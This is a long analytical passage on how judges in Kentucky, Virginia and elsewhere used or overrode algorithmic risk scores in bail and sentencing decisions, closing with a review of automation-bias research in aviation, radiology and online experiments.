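If most judges override badly, pressure to follow the tool might help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections and so had more reason to worry about public criticism. Their data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, and 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017.

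Just before the election, these judges became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but soon afterwards their decisions went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny won't lead judges to use the tool more effectively.

The result is good evidence that judges follow advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, but weaker evidence that following it did no good. The tool recommended detention in only 20% of these cases. Suppose the election lowered the release rate for those defendants by 10 percentage points, and that 29% of the extra people detained would otherwise have committed misconduct, the rate among released high-risk defendants in the larger study. Misconduct would then fall by only about 0.6 percentage points across all cases, which would be hard to detect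 with 17 judges. A fall in misconduct would also not by itself show that the judges had become better at choosing whom to detain, because they detained more people.

### Why the tool did better than judges here but not in Dane County

In Dane County, the judge made fewer false positives than the PSA's recommendations would have, and was clearly more accurate overall when needless cash bail was given enough weight. The mid-Atlantic results favor the algorithm instead, but the two studies examined different questions and different tools.

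| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Model alone | Scores ranked, with the cutoff at each judge's release rate | The county's fixed recommendation |
| Decision scored | Released or detained | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Bad outcome | Missed court or new arrest, combined | One outcome at a time |
| Weight on a needless restriction | Makes no difference | Changes the result |
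| Restricted by tool's recommendation | 15% | 36% |
| Restricted by judges | 17% | 25% |

Dane County's formula recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it, which put the formula at a disadvantage on false positives. Ranking defendants by score and recommending bail for the riskiest 25%, the same share on whom the judge imposed it, would have removed that disadvantage. The comparison would then have tested whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) identifies risky people better than the judge does, rather than whether the county had chosen a sensible cutoff.

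Fixing the release rate is only part of the explanation. Even on its own recommendations, the mid-Atlantic tool would have done better than the average judge. It would have released slightly more people than the judges did (84.5% against 82.8%), and an estimated 13.8% of them would have got into trouble, against 15.9% of those the judges released. That city's cutoff, unlike Dane County's, already roughly matched its judges' leniency. A tool with a harsh cutoff can therefore do worse than a judge even if it ranks defendants better.

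The Dane County judge also had the police account and sometimes heard from lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from the report alone, so they had less chance of learning something the tool had missed. The Dane County judge may also have been good at these decisions. Among the 62 mid-Atlantic judges, the misconduct rate was 6.6 points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th, though some of that gap is noise, so a trial that happened to involve one of the better judges could have favoured human judgment in either place.

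Neither group of researchers could have used the other's method. The Dane County data cover only one judge, so there is no range of lenient and strict judges from which to extrapolate, and it would be hard to score the PSA at a matched rate without new assumptions. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge saw the tool's advice throughout the study, so judges who had the advice can be compared with the tool alone, but not with judges who lacked it. The judges who did worse than the tool may still have made better decisions with its advice than without it.

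## Risk scores and release recommendations in Kentucky bail decisions

Kentucky's records allow a comparison that the mid-Atlantic data did not, because the advice to judges changed while the calculation of risk levels stayed the same. Judges were already used to hearing these levels when a new law attached a recommendation to most levels in June 2011.

### What the 2011 law changed

The number of people in Kentucky's jails and prisons grew quickly between 2000 and 2010, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes how judges set bail before and after the law. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge decided in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

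Before the call, the officer filled in the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which had 12 yes-or-no questions and a total score between 0 and 24 points. Judges heard only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 or more. For example, a defendant with another case pending (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) scored 13, which was moderate. Having no verified means of support added one more point, which made the level high.

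Until June 2011, the officer could leave the risk level out of the call. The new law required the call to include it and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

The recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were scored as low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted more people released, not because the scores required it.

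### How far release rose and how soon it fell back

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) uses records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. In the first months after the law, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The share who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Stevenson's article gives those two percentages for all defendants, but a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) gives them for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that release would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

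Release without payment can rise by 13 points while the overall release rate rises by only four because many defendants who have to post bail can afford it. When a judge lets one of them go without paying, the defendant saves the money and perhaps some hours in jail, but the release rate does not change. If the two figures described exactly the same cases, about nine of every 13 people who benefited would have been released anyway.

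After an initial rise, the release rate fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase in release without bail had also disappeared. So for a time, a larger share of defendants left jail without paying than before the law, but the overall release rate was no higher. This could happen if judges set bail amounts that fewer of the remaining defendants could pay. *Disparate Justice*, a later Kentucky Center for Economic Policy report on differences between counties, found money bail in nearly 60% of cases.

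Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also rose after the law, according to Stevenson. Some increase was likely, since people in jail can't miss court or commit crimes outside. The increase doesn't show whether judges made good choices about whom to release. Testing that would require a comparison at equal release rates, like the one in the mid-Atlantic city.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the reform's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. One of House Bill 463's roughly 110 sections required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If this kept low-risk people out of jail, the defendants who still came before judges would have been riskier on average, and the comparison would have understated the effect of the recommendation. Albright therefore excludes the offences that the citation rule covered.

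### Why most judges overrode the recommendation

The median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never did. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode only 12% of release recommendations, but an override there meant that the defendant stayed in jail, while in Kentucky it meant that the judge set money bail, which the defendant might pay. The mid-Atlantic tool also recommended roughly as many releases as the judges were already making. Judges may often agree with a tool simply because its cut-off suits them, whatever they think of its predictions.

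Stevenson and Doleac attribute the overrides to judges facing consequences for only one kind of mistake. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice a judge who jails someone harmless. Kentucky elects its judges, and The Intercept notes that they faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. Stevenson and Doleac contrast this with New Jersey, where governors appoint the judges and the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. The two governors in office around that time both supported the reform. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because New Jersey's reform involved much more than the tool.

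### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, and the Dane County trial gave the judge the scores and the recommendation on the same printout, so neither study can show how much a recommendation matters when the judge already knows the risk level. Albright used Kentucky's cut-off between 13 and 14 points to measure this. The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013, when the scoring did not change. "Lenient" here means the judge required no money.

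Comparing risk levels gives a first estimate. After June 2011, the share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. But people with low and high scores differ in many ways, and the law might have affected the two groups differently for some other reason.

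Defendants with 13 and 14 points are much more alike. Judges never heard the points, so they heard one of these things:

| | Before June 2011 | After June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant with 13 points | "Moderate" | "Moderate", with a recommendation of no money bail |
| Defendant with 14 points | "High" | "High", with no recommendation |
| Extra lenient decisions just below the cut-off | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

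The recommendation can't account for all 12.7 percentage points. A judge may be more lenient just because the officer said "moderate" instead of "high". People just above the cut-off are also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60%, against 40% just below). Both differences existed before the law, when they produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges made lenient decisions for 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

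### Allowing for judges who had not used the levels

The subtraction isolates the effect of the recommendation only if judges were using the risk levels before June 2011. In some calls, the officer may not have mentioned the level. For judges in those calls, the law introduced both the label "moderate" and the recommendation, so the 6.2 points would include some of the label's effect.

Albright estimates how often judges had used the risk levels before the law from the other cut-off, between 5 points (low) and 6 points (moderate). People on either side of it had no recommendation before June 2011 and the same recommendation afterwards, so only the word "low" or "moderate" differed. Judges were lenient 9.9 percentage points more often just below this cut-off than just above it after the law, and 7.9 points more often before it. If the word has the same effect whenever judges hear it, they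 must have been using it in about 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law.

The corrected estimate is:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − (1 − *u*) × *L*

Here *u* is the share of cases in which judges used the levels before the law, and *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", in percentage points. Nobody can observe *L* directly, but it has an upper limit. The 6.5-point gap before the law combined the effect of the word, in the share *u* of cases where judges used it, with the effect of the difference in felony convictions. If the convictions had no effect, then with *u* at 0.8, *L* would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for marginal cases. McKay's figure of 50% is an earlier estimate without this correction.

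The range understates the uncertainty because it treats the 80% as exact. That figure comes from a comparison that has less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, *L* could be as high as 13 points, and the formula would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect.

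A second check makes it unlikely that the risk information itself caused the increase in leniency. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour charge against someone with no risk points. Judges could tell from the call that these people were low risk, so hearing the word "low" would have added almost nothing. Judges were lenient in 66% of these cases before the law, and the rate rose by about 15 percentage points after it.

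Neither check separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of its legal force. The legislature had made release without money bail the default for these defendants, and judges had to give a reason to depart from it, though two words were enough. A recommendation without legal force, such as one a software company prints at the bottom of a report, might influence judges less.

The data end two years after the reform. Stevenson found that judges returned to their old habits, which suggests that an estimate for 2015 would have been smaller. But Kentucky had replaced the checklist with the PSA by then, so the same comparison was not possible.

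### How advice can lower the cost of a mistake

If a recommendation only told judges how risky a defendant was, it should have made no difference to a judge who already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed what judges stood to lose. In the model, a judge compares two expected costs. Money bail may put the defendant in jail, which has some cost to the judge. Release may lead to a missed court date or a new arrest, for which the public blames the judge. The judge sets money bail when:

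chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if released, and the judge would count the blame as a loss of 10. Money bail has a 40% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 4. The expected loss is 2.0 from release and 1.6 from bail, so the judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant gets into trouble, the judge can say that the law recommended release, so the loss from blame falls to 7. The expected loss from release drops to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant even though the forecast is still 20%.

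This model predicts more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, which is what happened. Judges elsewhere have also behaved as if recommendations protected them from blame. Albright cites reports that judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges facing re-election became more likely to follow the tool when it recommended detention, perhaps because a later crime would have looked worse if they had released the defendant against its recommendation.

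The Kentucky data fit other explanations too. A judge can't tell from the label "moderate" how many such defendants in 100 will miss court, and may take the state's recommendation to release them as a sign that the number is lower than the label suggested. The recommendation would then have changed the judge's forecast. This is less plausible for people with no risk points, whom judges already knew to be safe. Some judges may have thought they should do what the legislature wanted, or preferred not to have to give a reason. Albright has no direct measure of blame and describes the results as consistent with the model. All of these explanations have the same practical consequence for a court choosing a tool, because in each, judges respond to something other than the accuracy of the score.

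Albright cites two studies that found similar effects. Hausman (2024) found that release rates fell by 50% after US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines and found that calculation errors that made the recommended sentence too high or too low affected the sentence the judge gave. The sentencing result is a particular problem for courts that rely on judges to catch a tool's mistakes.

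### Different responses by county and race

A recommendation that is the same for everyone can widen differences between groups if judges respond to it differently. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found two reasons why white defendants gained more than Black defendants from Kentucky's 2011 law.

First, judges in counties with a larger share of white defendants responded more to the recommendation. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants, all Black or white. In one, 900 are white, and the rate of lenient decisions rises by 20 percentage points. In the other, 500 are white, and the rate rises by 5 points. Even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically, the rate across both counties rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants.

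Kentucky judges were also more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. Albright later presented the same pattern for defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Judges might have been reacting to something in the police account, which the score does not include, so this does not prove that race itself caused the overrides. The finding also has weaker support than the main result because the 2025 paper does not include it.

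Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial differences in detention once the analysis allowed for different trends between regions. This does not contradict Albright, who studied the bail decision, because a racial difference in who has to pay does not necessarily lead to one in who stays in jail. It still costs some defendants money.

### The same predictions with different advice

Kentucky later went beyond recommendations with a program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail and no decision by a judge. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, estimates that it cut the total hours that arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. These defendants faced less serious charges than most of those in the 2011 reform, so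 the results are not directly comparable. But the program avoided the main weakness of the 2011 law, which let judges return to their old habits.

Albright estimates that, for every 1,000 defendants just below the cut-off, judges released between 46 and 62 more without money bail because of the recommendation alone. A validation study of the checklist could not have shown Kentucky's legislature this effect, because the checklist gave a defendant the same score on June 7, 2011, as on June 9, so its standalone accuracy was the same on both days. Whether the additional releases were good decisions depends on how many of those defendants came back to court, which Albright's study of the recommendation did not measure.

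## Sentencing in Virginia, where judges weigh more than risk

Punishment is a legitimate aim in sentencing but not in Kentucky's bail decisions, so a sentencing judge can accept a tool's forecast and still reject its recommendation. Virginia is a good place to study this because, according to *Judging Risk*, it was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that judges could give low-risk drug and property offenders alternative sentences.

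### Who got a score and what the tool recommended

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds for violent offenders, the state set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission used the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to build a risk tool that would help choose that 25%. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission launched a revised version statewide in July 2002.

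The tool covers people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony who have no violent conviction, past or present, and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes defendants who sold large quantities of cocaine or committed an offence with a mandatory prison term. The score predicts whether the defendant will get a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Like the PSA, the tool is a checklist with points, but the version launched in 2002 also counted gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, compared with nine for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison as an adult.

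The commission chose a cut-off meant to identify the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk, and raised it by three points in July 2004. For defendants below the cut-off, the front page of the sentencing worksheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative punishment was probation or a shorter jail term if the guidelines recommended more than 12 months, and probation or another sentence without jail if they recommended 12 months or less. The worksheet made no recommendation for defendants above the cut-off.

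Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, and the tick only widened the range of sentences that complied with them, so a judge could comply by either diverting a low-risk defendant or imposing the usual sentence. A judge who went below the guidelines for someone without a tick had to give a written reason.

Judges also share these decisions with prosecutors. Almost nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and some plea agreements fixed the sentence. Lawyers could see the score while they negotiated, so some apparent overrides by judges were sentences the lawyers had negotiated.

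### How the study measured the tool's effect

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) evaluated the tool using the commission's records of felony sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published a revised version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Its online appendix (2023) gives new estimates for 64,675 felony cases from July 2000 to June 2004, two years on either side of the statewide launch.

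One part of the study compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. In the revised version, those just above it got sentences about 1.75 months longer (standard error 0.8), compared with an average of 10.7 months. In the 2019 version, they were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. The comparison would fail if the officials who filled in the worksheets had lowered some scores to get certain defendants below the cut-off, but defendants' age, race and criminal record did not change abruptly at the cut-off.

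That comparison covers only people near the cut-off. To measure the effect on everyone eligible, the researchers took the change in their outcomes after July 2002 and subtracted the change for other felony defendants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all felony sentencing, such as a statewide turn towards harsher punishment. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

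### Sentences moved but the totals did not

| Effect on eligible defendants | 2019 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +0.3 points (0.8) | +1.0 points (0.8) |
| Sentence length | about +3% (2) | about +4% (2) |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +1.0 points (0.5) | +0.8 points (0.5) |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | – | +1.6 points (0.6) |

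Standard errors are in brackets. The tool was meant to reduce incarceration, but neither version found a reduction. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief, the raw share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison rose from 81% to 82%, and the share who got a diversion fell from 34% to 33%.

Judges responded to the scores by lengthening some sentences and shortening others. Defendants with higher predicted risk already got longer sentences before 2002, and the revised estimates imply that this relationship became about a quarter steeper afterwards. In the 2019 version, sentences rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by about 7% for the safest fifth, both relative to the middle fifth. The worksheet could only recommend leniency, so judges apparently treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

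Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders. In rape cases, a high score raised only the top of the recommended range, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences fell by about 24% overall. They suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if a lenient sentence later looked like a mistake. In a separate law journal article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that sentences rose for sexual assault, where a high score also raised the bottom of the range.

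Moving prison time from safer to riskier defendants should reduce crime if the scores are informative, but the study found no such reduction. Before the tool arrived, about 19% of eligible defendants were reconvicted within three years of sentencing. The revised estimate of the change in that rate has a 95% interval from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, so any benefit was very small. This is a much firmer conclusion than the Dane County trial allows. The 2019 estimate was a statistically significant rise of one point, but the revised estimate is not significant. The revised version also adds a measure that counts from release, which shows a significant rise. This is weak evidence that the tool did harm, because it is one of many measures in the appendix and a similar measure using new charges shows no clear change.

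### How use of the tool faded

Stevenson and Doleac re-estimated the gap in sentences at the cut-off for overlapping two-year periods. The gap was widest in the tool's first two years and had shrunk by the second period. In most later periods, they could not rule out that it was zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got a diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Some of that fall may come from the raising of the cut-off in July 2004, which added riskier people to the low-risk group, but that change doesn't explain why the gap at the cut-off shrank.

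Judges may have paid attention because the tool was new and they had just been trained, or they may have tried it and learned little from it. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said of the tool, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges may also have had no alternative programme to send people to. *Risk and Resources*, a study that used 24 interviews, found that the local availability of such programmes influenced how courts used the results.

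Courts were barely using the tool when Virginia revised it in 2013 and dropped employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found that the revision led to no change in incarceration, sentence length, racial gaps or reconviction.

### Whether the tool was too weak to help

The tool's standalone accuracy was low. In pairs of defendants where only one was later reconvicted, it gave that defendant the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to the revised study's appendix. The researchers' own machine-learning model, which used more information, including race, reached 59%. The New York bail model reached about 69%, but part of the gap arises because Virginia's tool scores only people convicted of similar nonviolent offences, who are hard to tell apart.

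A standalone test would therefore have given Virginia reason not to expect much. But the scores were somewhat informative, since among defendants who were not incarcerated, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest. Prison also prevented some crime. In the 2019 version, defendants just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. The tool's weakness may explain the small gains, but judges also declined to use one of its most informative facts.

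### Leniency for young defendants

Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them more points. Among defendants with the same recommended sentence, those aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely than younger ones to count as low risk. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Young people are more impulsive and more easily pressured by friends, many grow out of crime, and prison may do them more lasting harm. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, imagines a judge sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends drew her into stealing a car. Her age raises her risk score even though it makes her less blameworthy.

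Virginia's judges were mostly lenient toward young defendants. In the revised study, defendants under 23 got sentences about 24% shorter than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence. The gap hardly changed when the researchers compared defendants who had the same judge. In the 2019 version, young defendants were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get a diversion, whether or not the worksheet recommended one. When judges disregarded age, what remained of the risk score was mostly criminal record, which the sentencing guidelines already count.

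Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool still made young defendants about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and made their sentences about 12% longer. Judges only partly offset the points the tool adds for youth.

### What strict adherence would have done

Both versions of the study simulate what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The 2019 version reports only the effects on age and race gaps. The 2024 article also stresses that incarceration would have fallen. Its size depends on what "diversion" means for people whom the guidelines would send to prison, because the worksheet allowed either probation or a shorter jail term. The appendix tries four rules:

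| Rule | All eligible defendants | Young relative to older | Black relative to other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for anyone at low risk; actual sentences for the rest | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| The same, but 12 months in jail for low-risk people whom the guidelines would send to prison | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| Second rule, with the average sentence for similar cases given to everyone else | +5 | +11 | −2 |
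| First rule, with the average sentence for similar cases given to everyone else | −7 | +16 | +1 |
| *What actually happened* | *+1* | *+4 to +5* | *−3 to 0* |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance of jail or prison. The rise under the third rule is probably an artefact of imposing average sentences. An average of many sentences is almost never exactly zero, so the rule locks up people above the cut-off whom judges had diverted. Average sentence length fell under all four rules, by roughly 12% to 51%.

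Young defendants would have done worse relative to older ones under every rule, by two to four times as much as they actually did. The effect on Black defendants is much less certain. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac estimated a relative rise of 3.7 points, but none of the four revised estimates is clearly different from zero. Under the first rule, Black defendants would have seen their sentences lengthen by about 18% relative to those of other defendants, because they were less likely to count as low risk and so gained less from automatic diversion.

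The simulations don't estimate the effect on crime, because Stevenson and Doleac thought it too speculative to guess what people in prison would have done on probation. If judges had strictly followed the risk assessment, more low-risk people would have been in the community, and some of them would have reoffended.

### Errors or other aims

There is a good case that many overrides were mistakes. Judges diverted only 44% of the people whom the worksheet recommended for diversion, although Virginia had adopted the tool to divert more people. According to the 2018 brief, the strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk defendants and the most lenient almost 70%, so a defendant's sentence depended heavily on the judge. If judges overrode the tool because they predicted risk better, their overrides should have tracked actual risk. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score and found no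 sign of this, though their score used only recorded facts and would miss anything a judge learned in court.

In the judges' defence, the law has never made minimising reconvictions their only goal. Every state has a separate, more lenient justice system for juveniles, and lawmakers in some states have extended similar treatment to people in their early twenties. A judge who diverts a 20-year-old despite a high score may agree that the risk is high but be lenient because of the offender's age. Stevenson and Doleac lean towards this explanation in the published version of their paper, which says that the pattern of overrides suggests "alternative objectives".

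This explains the treatment of young defendants better than it explains the rest. Judges also have reasons other than forecasts and lawful aims. Virginia's legislature appoints them for eight-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a judge may refuse a diversion to avoid blame if the defendant commits another crime. Judges had to give written reasons for leniency outside the guidelines, and these might help to separate the motives, although judges are unlikely to write that they wanted to avoid criticism.

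### Two defendants and one missing number

At sentencing, nobody can say which decision was correct until someone decides how much each aim matters.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge sentences two people and the forecasts for both are perfect. One is 20, played a small part in a theft, and has a 30% chance of committing a new felony if diverted from prison. The other is 45, planned a fraud that emptied an elderly man's savings, and has a 15% chance. A new felony counts as a loss of 10 and a prison term as a loss of 2, and we assume that prison prevents the new felony. Imprisoning the younger defendant or diverting the older one adds a loss of *d*, because the sentence would not match what the crime deserves.

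The tool recommends diversion only for the older defendant, which can be treated as advising prison for the younger one. The judge does the opposite in both cases, sending the older defendant to prison and diverting the younger.

| Weight on deserved punishment (*d*) | Younger: loss if diverted / imprisoned | Older: loss if diverted / imprisoned | Judge correct | Tool correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
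| 0 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 / 2.75 | 2.25 / 2.0 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The judge's accuracy goes from 0% to 100% and the tool's from 100% to 0%, although the defendants, decisions and forecasts stay the same. A validation study would give the tool a perfect score in every row. The weight *ℓ* in Dane County raised a milder version of this problem, because it compared two ways of being wrong about the same forecast. Here the answer also depends on blame, which the score isn't designed to measure.

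Some errors don't depend on *d*, such as treating the riskier of two equally blameworthy defendants more leniently. Rambachan and Ludwig test for this kind of mistake. Allowing New York's bail judges a different cut-off for young defendants barely changed how many judges failed the test. At least in New York, this counts against Stevenson and Doleac's suggestion that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors by ignoring leniency for the young.

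Comparing sentences by race is another such check. In the revised study, Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. The cases may have differed in ways the worksheets don't record, but if they didn't, no weighting of the lawful aims of sentencing would justify the longer sentences.

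## Automation bias and selective adherence

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode their tools, but critics of computer advice usually worry about automation bias, which means accepting automated advice without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Much of the early research was on pilots, whose cockpits were gaining computers meant to reduce human error.

### Errors of commission and omission

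*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt from the computer. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it.

Both kinds of error can happen in a bail court. Suppose the report recommends cash bail because of two missed court dates, and the file shows that the defendant was in hospital on both days. A judge who imposes bail without weighing the hospital stays makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that a 30-year-old with no record faces a charge of serious assault, and the police account describes threats to kill the victim. The PSA gives 2 points for the violent charge, two short of a violence flag. A judge who sees no flag and does not read the police account makes an error of omission.

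Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that indicated which button to press and when. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

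| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| **All events** | **100** | **83.7** | **88.7** |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts, although the correct gauges were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong prompts.

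The students with the aid got five more events right overall than those without it, because its correct prompts helped them more than its failures hurt them. The 1999 article reports that students without the aid outperformed the others, which is true of the events where the aid failed. The averages in the table imply that, if students kept responding to the aid in the same way, it would have had to fail on about one event in five before it stopped being useful. A test of automation bias that covers only the events where the aid fails can therefore make a useful aid look harmful.

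Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said that a computer message alone was not enough reason to shut down an engine.

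Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of clinical decision aids in *Automation bias* and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An error rate of 30% is high for a product, and the errors came straight after a perfect start, so these figures are better evidence of how far people can be misled than of how often it happens in a clinic.

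### When people check less

Workload is the best-supported cause. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of the research that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not fix it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also identifies the end of a shift as a risky time. A duty judge with a few minutes per defendant works under similar conditions.

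Trust matters too, because people who have seen a system do well stop expecting errors and are less likely to catch them. But the students in the flight experiment followed most of their aid's wrong prompts even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its prompts were correct, when the true figure was 94%. People can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to check a particular prompt.

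Errors in a risk score can also be harder to catch. The students only had to look at a gauge, but a correctly calculated score can be wrong with nothing in the file to show it. The flight and mammogram studies therefore measure how often people miss errors they could have caught, not how they respond to errors nobody could have seen.

### Lay people using risk scores

The experiments closest to bail decisions used members of the public. Green and Chen recruited 554 American online workers in June 2018 for *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again. About half of the workers also saw a risk score. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

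The workers earned a reward for accuracy equal to 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a missed court date or new arrest and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

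The score improved people's estimates, but only about 60% as much as copying it would have. On average, their estimates fell about 61% of the way from the estimates of people without the score to the score itself. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30% and the score was 50%, people with it would average about 42%. People who reported more confidence did worse, and people's opinions of the score's accuracy had no detectable relationship to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

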